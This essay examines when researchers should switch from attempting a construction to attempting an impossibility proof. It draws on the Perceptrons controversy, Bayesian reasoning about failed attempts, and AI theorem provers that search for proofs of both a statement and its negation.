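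The best-known example in AI is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. People often blame it for a long decline in research on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. How much blame it deserves is disputed.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. In the version that Minsky and Papert studied, a grid of light-sensitive points sends signals to a layer of association units through fixed connections. An output unit adds up the signals from these units, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights.

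Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 points, and each association unit was connected to at most 40 of them (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Deciding whether all the active points on a 100 by 100 grid form one connected figure also requires association units with many connections, each to many hundreds of points.

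The simplest example has two inputs and no association units. The output unit should fire if exactly one input is active. Let the weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. Each input must be enough to make the unit fire by itself, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so $\theta \ge 0$. But then

$$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta,$$

so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

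Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the output unit receives a total of 1 when one input is on and $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ when both are. Networks with many layers can repeat this step to combine the results from small areas, so they can find the parity of a large grid without any unit connected directly to all of it.

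Researchers knew by the early 1960s that intermediate layers would help, but they had no good method for training them. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about whether one existed. They gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Their book combined theorems about a restricted class of networks with a guess about networks outside it. The guess turned out to be wrong in the 1980s, when researchers trained networks with several layers by back-propagation, which works backwards from the output error to adjust the weights in every layer.

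David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the simple version typical. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. If the aim was to model human perception, he didn't think a machine should have to do better.

Olazaran (1996) interviewed many of the people involved and concludes, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, that researchers widely took the theorems to show that neural networks as a whole weren't worth pursuing. Minsky encouraged this reading. In 1981, a journalist quoted him as saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate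 symbols according to explicit rules. Its supporters had an interest in presenting the question as settled.

The book's effect is probably exaggerated. Olazaran's thesis shows that the decline began before 1969. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) stopped working on neural networks in 1966, when funding for its machine ran out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared.

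The decline also had technical causes. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, an interviewee says that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because nobody could work out how to train several layers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* argues that the hardware would have been too expensive anyway, since a network needs many circuits working at once while an ordinary computer reuses a few.

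Neural network research was declining before Minsky and Papert published their book, so publication didn't start the decline, but the book's arguments may still have contributed to it. According to Olazaran, many of those arguments were well known by the mid-1960s and had already harmed the research. Olazaran also thinks that Minsky, who had been a consultant to the SRI group, probably influenced the group's change of direction.

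Some popular accounts also blame the book for an "AI winter", a collapse in funding for AI in general. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* argues that the field kept growing through the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. This is good evidence against a general collapse, but the figures don't count neural network researchers separately, so they are also consistent with symbolic AI growing at the expense of neural networks, as Olazaran describes.

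Minsky and Papert are not neutral witnesses either. Papert (1988) compares the standard history to a fairy tale in which he was given a role. In a passage Olazaran quotes, Papert blames the field's liking for universal verdicts and says that more than half of the book reports favourable findings. Neural networks had revived by then, so he had a reason to play down the book's part in their earlier decline.

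The lack of a training method was probably the main cause of the decline in neural network research, and *Perceptrons* mostly made it harder for anyone to start again. Stephen Grossberg, who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, complained of its authors' "dampening effects". Many people remembered the book's theorems as broader than they were, but nobody can say how many years this delayed research.

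### The costs of switching too late

Lynch writes that the most obvious use of an impossibility result is to show when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. Without one, a field can stay divided for years. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the consensus theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

Failing to recognize an obstruction wastes effort. Until someone finds the impossibility proof, people may also rely on guarantees that nobody can keep. After the consensus theorem, for example, system designers had to revise their claims. Reviewers also have to examine each new version of a construction that cannot work, as they did with Swart's programs.

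Switching late to an impossibility proof can also delay the constructions that the proof would have suggested. Lynch lists several randomised algorithms designed to get around proved limits. In one example, identical processes connected in a ring have to choose a leader. If they all start in the same state, follow the same deterministic program and take their steps together, they will always be in the same state as each other, so none of them can become the only leader. Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh solved this problem with randomised algorithms, which allow identical processes to behave differently. Someone who had kept adjusting deterministic programs would have had less reason to try randomisation.

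The harm from switching to an impossibility proof too late is usually easier to see than the harm from giving up on a construction too early. A field that switches late leaves a series of failed constructions and, eventually, a proof that they had to fail. A researcher who gives up too early may leave nothing behind, and people learn of the mistake only if someone else later succeeds.

### Which attempts get recorded

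Successful switches from construction to impossibility proof are much more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones, because someone who spends months looking for an impossibility proof and finds neither a proof nor a construction has little to publish. A survey of proofs therefore can't show how many attempts people abandoned. Lynch counted more than 100 impossibility proofs, but she didn't search systematically and admitted that she may have given too much weight to her own.

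The failed attempts we know about usually appear in accounts of a later success. Impagliazzo and Rudich mention their flawed proofs in the paper that contains a correct one, and Merkle describes his failed attempt when he explains how he found his protocol. Lynch might never have mentioned her group's attempt to strengthen the packet-header theorem if other researchers hadn't published a counterexample algorithm.

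The published cases therefore make switching look quicker and more successful than it probably is. They may also make the signs look more reliable. Once a proof exists, it is easy to pick out the earlier failures that pointed to it. Even the system designer who found the consensus theorem unsurprising probably couldn't have stated it beforehand. Similar patterns of failure that didn't lead to a proof are much harder to find in the literature.

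The outcome of a debate also affects how people later write its history. Olazaran found that people rewrote the official history of the perceptron debate after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. If neural networks had not revived, people might now regard Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with several layers as good judgement.

Lynch's estimate that her intuitions were wrong about half the time is unusual because it includes her mistakes. But she can only have known an intuition was wrong once somebody had settled the problem, so even this estimate leaves out the problems for which she could neither find a solution nor prove that none existed.

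## How much failures should count and how to divide effort

Lynch estimates that her intuitions about which way a problem would go were wrong about half the time. Someone in her position might begin by giving even odds that a solution exists, and then ask how much each failed attempt should lower that figure. Suppose a solution exists with probability $p$, and that each attempt would find it with probability $q$ if it does. If the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-q)^n$ if there is a solution and 1 if there is none. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a solution exists is now

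$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, this gives:

| Chance $q$ that an attempt succeeds | Independent failures | Probability that a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.27 |

Ten failures can halve a researcher's confidence or barely change it, depending on $q$. Halving the odds takes about seven failures if $q$ is 0.1, but about 35 if $q$ is 0.02.

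The third row also applies to ten attempts that count as only two independent ones because they share most of their assumptions, as Swart's revised programs did.

People who agree about the record of failures can therefore disagree about what it shows. William Gasarch's third poll of researchers on P versus NP and related questions appeared in 2019 as a guest article in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. It also asked whether computers can factor whole numbers in polynomial time. Tom Wong thought it unlikely, because so much effort had gone into looking for a method. Peter Shor, who found a fast factoring algorithm for quantum computers, answered that he didn't really see why it shouldn't be possible. Wong's argument works only if $q$ is fairly high, meaning that past researchers would probably have found a method if one existed.

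For some attempts $q$ is close to zero. Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions to P versus NP. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020), a post on Lipton's blog, counts 116 entries on the list, of which 62 claim that P = NP and 49 claim that P ≠ NP. Nearly all specialists believe that P ≠ NP, so most of the 62 probably came from non-specialists. The failure of these 62 attempts is very weak evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

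### When the difficulty is unknown

Nobody knows $q$ exactly, so long runs of failures are less informative than the formula suggests. Suppose $q$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.02. After 50 failures, the probability that a solution exists falls from 50% to 16%, whereas using the average value of 0.06 throughout would give 4%. The failures are also evidence that any solution is hard to find, which makes each further failure weaker evidence that none exists.

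A solution may also exist but be out of reach of present tools. If the initial 50% probability of a solution is split equally between one that current methods can find and one that they can't, then after ten failures with $q = 0.1$, the probability is 10% for a findable solution, 30% for an unreachable one, and 60% for impossibility. Further failures can never push the total probability of a solution below a third, because attempts are equally certain to fail whether a solution is unreachable or doesn't exist.

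In both cases, another attempt with the same tools has about a 1% chance of success. The cases differ when a new tool becomes available. If the tool brings every previously unreachable solution within reach, the probability of a reachable solution rises from 10% to 40%, and the earlier failures are no reason against trying again. Multilinear maps were such a tool for indistinguishability obfuscation.

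Failed impossibility proofs are evidence that a solution exists. If an attempted proof would succeed with probability $r$ when no solution exists, then $m$ failed proofs multiply the odds in favour of a solution by $1/(1-r)^m$. Ten failed proofs cancel out ten failed constructions if $r$ equals $q$, the probability that an attempted construction succeeds when a solution exists. If $q$ is 0.1 and $r$ is only 0.02, the same twenty failures lower the probability of a solution from 50% to 30%.

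This difference is behind a dispute about whether P equals NP. The complexity theorist Emanuele Viola believes they are equal, partly because researchers have found more significant algorithms than lower bounds. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, answers that we should expect this whether or not they are equal, since a lower bound has to exclude every algorithm. In other words, $r$ is small, so decades without a lower bound are weak evidence that none is true.

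### Returning to abandoned approaches

The formula treats attempts as single events, but a researcher usually has several approaches and must decide how long to work on each. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher who can think up new approaches at a cost and divide her effort among those she has. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and she can't tell which. A valid approach tends to succeed quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard.

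A researcher who knows how hard the problem is should work on each approach up to a fixed limit, then drop it for good and think of another. If she doesn't know, failure on a second approach can raise the chance that the first is valid. For example, suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and half of all approaches are valid. A month on a valid approach succeeds with probability 90% if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. After a month of failure on approach A, the chance that A is valid is 33%. After a month of failure on approach B as well, the problem is more likely to be hard, so A's failure is weaker evidence that A is invalid, and the chance that A is valid rises to 38%.

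Wu proves that a researcher's best policy alternates between working only on a new approach and dividing effort equally among all the approaches so far. As the search goes on, she puts more work into each approach before thinking of another. She stops generating approaches after a finite number only if a "hard" problem is impossible, and never stops if it is only slow to solve. In the slow case, enough failure convinces her that all her existing approaches are flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem, so her opinion of its difficulty drifts back to where it started.

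The model gives a good reason not to treat abandoned approaches as refuted. It is less useful for deciding when to change direction, because the researcher in it has no way to prove impossibility and can only keep trying. Wu's main analysis also assumes that approaches are valid or flawed independently, which is doubtful when they share an assumption.

A researcher may not need an accurate estimate of her chances to decide when to leave a project. *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, describes a model by Ilia Tsetlin, Kevin McCardle and Robert Winkler in which the best time to stop hardly depends on the probability of success, as long as that probability is below about 50%. It depends mainly on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones are usually finished, so a researcher with many other ideas should move on sooner.

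### Where the starting probability comes from

A researcher could begin with the record of similar problems. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) examined 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 of which had been proved or disproved. The simplest model that fitted the data was a constant 1% chance of resolution each year, or an average wait of 100 years. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* fitted a similar curve to a list updated in 2020 and found a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of resolution each year.

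At such rates, a decade without a result is only weak evidence that no construction exists. If the field has a 1% chance each year of finding a construction that exists, ten years without one lower the probability that it exists from 50% to 47%, and 50 years lower it to 38%. If the field is equally likely to find an impossibility proof when no construction exists, years without either result don't change the probability.

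These rates probably underestimate how quickly mathematicians solve ordinary problems. Hisano and Sornette think that their list lacks many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve, since problems tend to become famous by going unsolved for a long time. They also doubt that the data support any firm conclusion, because the number of mathematicians has grown so much.

They nevertheless estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. This seems too high even under their own model. At a constant 1% a year, it matches the chance of settling a conjecture within 53 years, the time from Stephen Cook's precise statement of the problem in 1971 to 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and at the same rate the chance of settling it in the remaining 12 years was only about 11%.

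A constant rate also means that a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being resolved in a given year. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), another post on Lipton's blog, compares this with a rule based only on age. Under that rule, a conjecture encountered at a random point in its lifetime has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of its present age. For an 87-year-old conjecture, both methods give about a 75% chance of another 29 years. For a 200-year-old one, the age rule gives a 75% chance of another 67 years, and the constant rate only 51%. The data fit a constant rate fairly well but are too sparse to exclude other patterns. If conjectures differ in difficulty, the old ones still open should be harder than average, as with the uncertain $q$ above.

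None of this indicates which way a conjecture will go, but one can ask specialists. Gasarch's polls on whether P differs from NP provide little evidence that further years of failure to find an algorithm changed anyone's mind. The share who thought that P differs from NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. But 22% answered in 2002 that they didn't know, whereas nobody did in 2019, perhaps because Gasarch had switched to an online form with fixed answers. Among those who chose a side, the share was 87%, then 91%, then 88%. In 2019, it was 99% among people known to have thought seriously about the problem.

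Polls count how many people hold an opinion but don't measure how sure they are. Ryan Williams published his own probabilities, giving only an 80% chance that P differs from NP and even odds that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute more than constant-depth circuits whose gates take majority votes. Fortnow considers a 20% chance that P equals NP "nearly 20% too high". He objects that people who cite past surprises ignore the far more numerous theorems that turned out as expected, and says that complexity theory had produced no surprise of that size since the early 1990s. His objection to selective examples is a good one, but his claim about surprises is weaker than it was in 2018, because the low-memory algorithm for Tree Evaluation and Williams's simulation of time in much less memory came later.

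### Acting on an unlikely possibility

*Guessing Again* (2011), also from Lipton's blog, quotes a physicist who asked his colleagues how likely quantum chromodynamics was to be right. It is now the accepted theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but none of them gave it more than a 5% chance then, even though all of them were working on it. He took this to mean that they were more confident than they wanted to admit. But it would also have been reasonable to work on a theory with a 5% chance if every alternative was less promising.

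What a researcher should compare is the expected value of each direction per unit of effort. For a construction this is

$$\frac{P q V + B}{T},$$

where $P$ is the probability that a reachable solution exists, $V$ is the value of finding it, $B$ is the expected value of anything else the attempt produces, and $T$ is the time it takes. For an impossibility proof, $P$ is the probability that no solution exists, $r$ replaces $q$, and $V$, $B$ and $T$ have their own values.

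Suppose ten failures have reduced the probability of a solution to 26%, as in the first row of the table. A construction would be worth 100 units, and another attempt at one takes three months and has $q = 0.1$. If we ignore by-products, that attempt is worth $0.26 \times 0.1 \times 100 / 3 \approx 0.9$ units a month. An impossibility proof would be worth only 40 units, and $r$ is 0.02, but a first attempt takes only two weeks. That attempt is worth $0.74 \times 0.02 \times 40 / 0.5 \approx 1.2$ units a month, even though it has only a 1.5% chance of success.

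By-products can matter more than the chance of a proof. Attempting a proof may force the researcher to define the problem properly, or show what a construction would need, as it did for Merkle. If these by-products are worth 1 unit on average, the attempt is worth about 3.2 units a month. But if the researcher is still 90% confident that a solution exists, the construction is worth 3 units a month and the impossibility attempt about 2.2, nearly all of it from by-products. If the by-products were worth 1.5 units, attempting the proof would be slightly better, even with a 0.2% chance of success. Later attempts should yield less, though, because the problem needs defining only once.

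The probability that a statement is true also differs from the probability that someone will prove it soon. Gasarch asked people who believe that P differs from NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that the problem had been settled, but not which way. Of 89 people, 17 switched to thinking that the classes were equal. Gasarch had expected more to switch and would have switched himself. Someone who gives 90% to the classes being different might also think that, if they are equal, an algorithm is 20 times as likely to appear tomorrow as a lower bound is if they differ. After the announcement, the odds in favour of equality are then $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ to 0.9, which is a probability of about 69%. Fortnow answered that it would depend on who the theorists were, since specialists in lower bounds would presumably have proved a lower bound.

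### The cost of alternating

Suppose finding a construction would take $x$ months of work and finding an impossibility proof would take $y$. At least one of these is infinite, because a construction and an impossibility proof can't both exist. A researcher who picks the wrong direction and stays with it never finishes. If she divides her time equally and keeps her progress whenever she switches, she finishes in at most twice the shorter time.

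She can also divide her time unequally. If she spends nine tenths of it on constructions and the rest on impossibility proofs, a construction that needs nine months of work takes ten months, and an impossibility proof that needs one month of work also takes ten. Giving a small share to the unlikely direction therefore delays her only slightly if her main guess is right, and limits the time she loses if it is wrong. This limit holds only if one of the searches can succeed. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and four of the 100 people in Gasarch's first poll thought that P versus NP was one of them.

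Alternating takes more work if each switch loses the progress made so far. Computer scientists study this as a search along a line. Someone is looking for an object that is at least 1 unit away, but doesn't know how far or in which direction, and has to walk back through the starting point to try the other side. A good strategy is to walk 1 unit to the right, return to the start, then walk 2 units to the left, and keep switching sides, doubling the distance each time.

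In the worst case, the object is just beyond a point at distance $D$ where the searcher turns back. Before reaching it, she walks out and back to every turning point up to distance $2D$, which comes to $2(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2D) = 8D - 2$. She then walks about $D$ more, so the total is just under nine times the distance to the object. No deterministic strategy can guarantee a smaller factor. Turning back at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on would be much worse, because the total would grow with the square of the distance.

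Research is usually somewhere between these two cases. Written definitions and partial results remain usable after a switch, but a researcher may need days to recover her sense of why a particular proof is stuck. The more she loses, the longer she should work in one direction before switching, and the longer each period should be compared with the one before. If failures in one direction supply ideas for the other, as they did for Lynch's group, alternating can increase the work by even less than a factor of two.

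### Dividing the work between people

Two people can avoid switching if one works on the construction and the other on the impossibility proof. They use as much total effort as one person who alternates but finish in half the time. They should still talk to each other, since one person's failed proof may contain an idea the other needs for the construction.

*Guessing Again* repeats its authors' advice to work on both sides of every hard question, but a field doesn't automatically divide its effort this way. If 100 researchers all think the same direction has a 90% chance of being right, and each works on the likelier direction, nobody works on the other. The field might then gain more from one of them switching than from keeping all 100 on the same side.

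A rule for dividing effort follows from how the benefit of research grows with resources when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt uses simple models of this ignorance to conclude that the expected benefit often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling then adds the same amount, so going from one researcher to two is worth as much as going from 50 to 100.

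Suppose both directions follow this pattern, with benefits $a \log x$ for constructions and $b \log y$ for impossibility proofs, where $x$ and $y$ are the effort spent on each. For a fixed total effort, the combined benefit is greatest when an extra hour is worth the same on either side. This means $a/x = b/y$, so effort should be divided in the ratio $a:b$. If one direction is nine times as promising as the other, it should get 90% of the effort. The logarithm is only an approximation and fails for very small amounts of effort, but the conclusion that the less promising direction should still get some effort requires little more than diminishing returns.

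Some people divide their own time this way. András Salamon told Gasarch that he thinks P differs from NP but aims to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if they were equal.

### Provers that try both directions

Automated theorem provers now routinely search for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. DeepSeek-Prover, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, learned from proofs that it found itself. Its developers first used a language model to translate about 870,000 school and undergraduate problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Even after they filtered the results, at least 20% of the statements were false, so a search for their proofs could never succeed. The developers therefore ran both searches at once for each statement and stopped as soon as either succeeded.

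Suppose 80 out of 100 statements are true, each true statement or true negation takes ten attempts to prove, and the limit is 100 attempts per statement. Searching only for proofs of the statements takes $80 \times 10 + 20 \times 100 = 2{,}800$ attempts. Dividing attempts equally between each statement and its negation takes $100 \times 20 = 2{,}000$, and also provides 20 more proofs to learn from. If fewer than about one statement in nine were false, dividing the attempts would take more of them in total, though it would still provide extra proofs.

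DeepSeek's training data eventually contained eight million formal statements with proofs. The resulting model solved 46.3% of a standard set of competition problems with 64 attempts at each, compared with 23% for GPT-4. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from trying to prove both a statement and its negation.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same idea on a larger scale. Its developers turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements and trained the system by having it try to prove or disprove them. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, together with a separate system for geometry, scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. A computer can switch between a statement and its negation without loss, so the factor of two applies, but only to problems precise enough to have a formal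 negation.

Results from 2026 suggest that AI systems can let mathematicians test, with little effort, the direction that most people consider wrong. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among $n$ points in a plane. He conjectured that the number of such pairs grows barely faster than $n$, and most mathematicians agreed. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, an internal OpenAI model disproved this during a routine evaluation by constructing an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more pairs. Will Sawin then showed that the number exceeds $n^{1.014}$ for infinitely many $n$. Eighty years without a counterexample had been weaker evidence than it seemed, perhaps because the best mathematicians had spent more time trying to prove the conjecture than trying to refute it.

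On 1 August OpenAI announced ten further advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes the mathematician Noga Alon as saying that such models are "changing dramatically" how people do mathematical research. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that GPT 5.6 Pro solved two problems at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on each. For these two problems, even an expert's failures were poor evidence of difficulty.

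Announcements of successes don't show how often a system fails. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 project that did report this, settled 9 of 353 formally stated Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). At such rates, a failure by the system barely changes the odds for any one problem. A thousand failed runs aren't independent failures either, because they all rely on the same training and may miss the same idea.

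AI agents can also give up too early. *SailSearch* (2026) describes a project in which agents looked for especially hard cases of optimisation problems. One agent repeatedly took a few small failed tests as reason to abandon a whole family of approaches, and assumed that hard cases had to be above a certain size. A human challenged this and asked a second agent for new ideas. The second agent proposed six, one of which led to the project's final set of hard cases. When the first agent again recommended giving up after small tests, the second agent asked it, as the human had earlier, to separate the configurations it had tested from its conclusions about the larger class.
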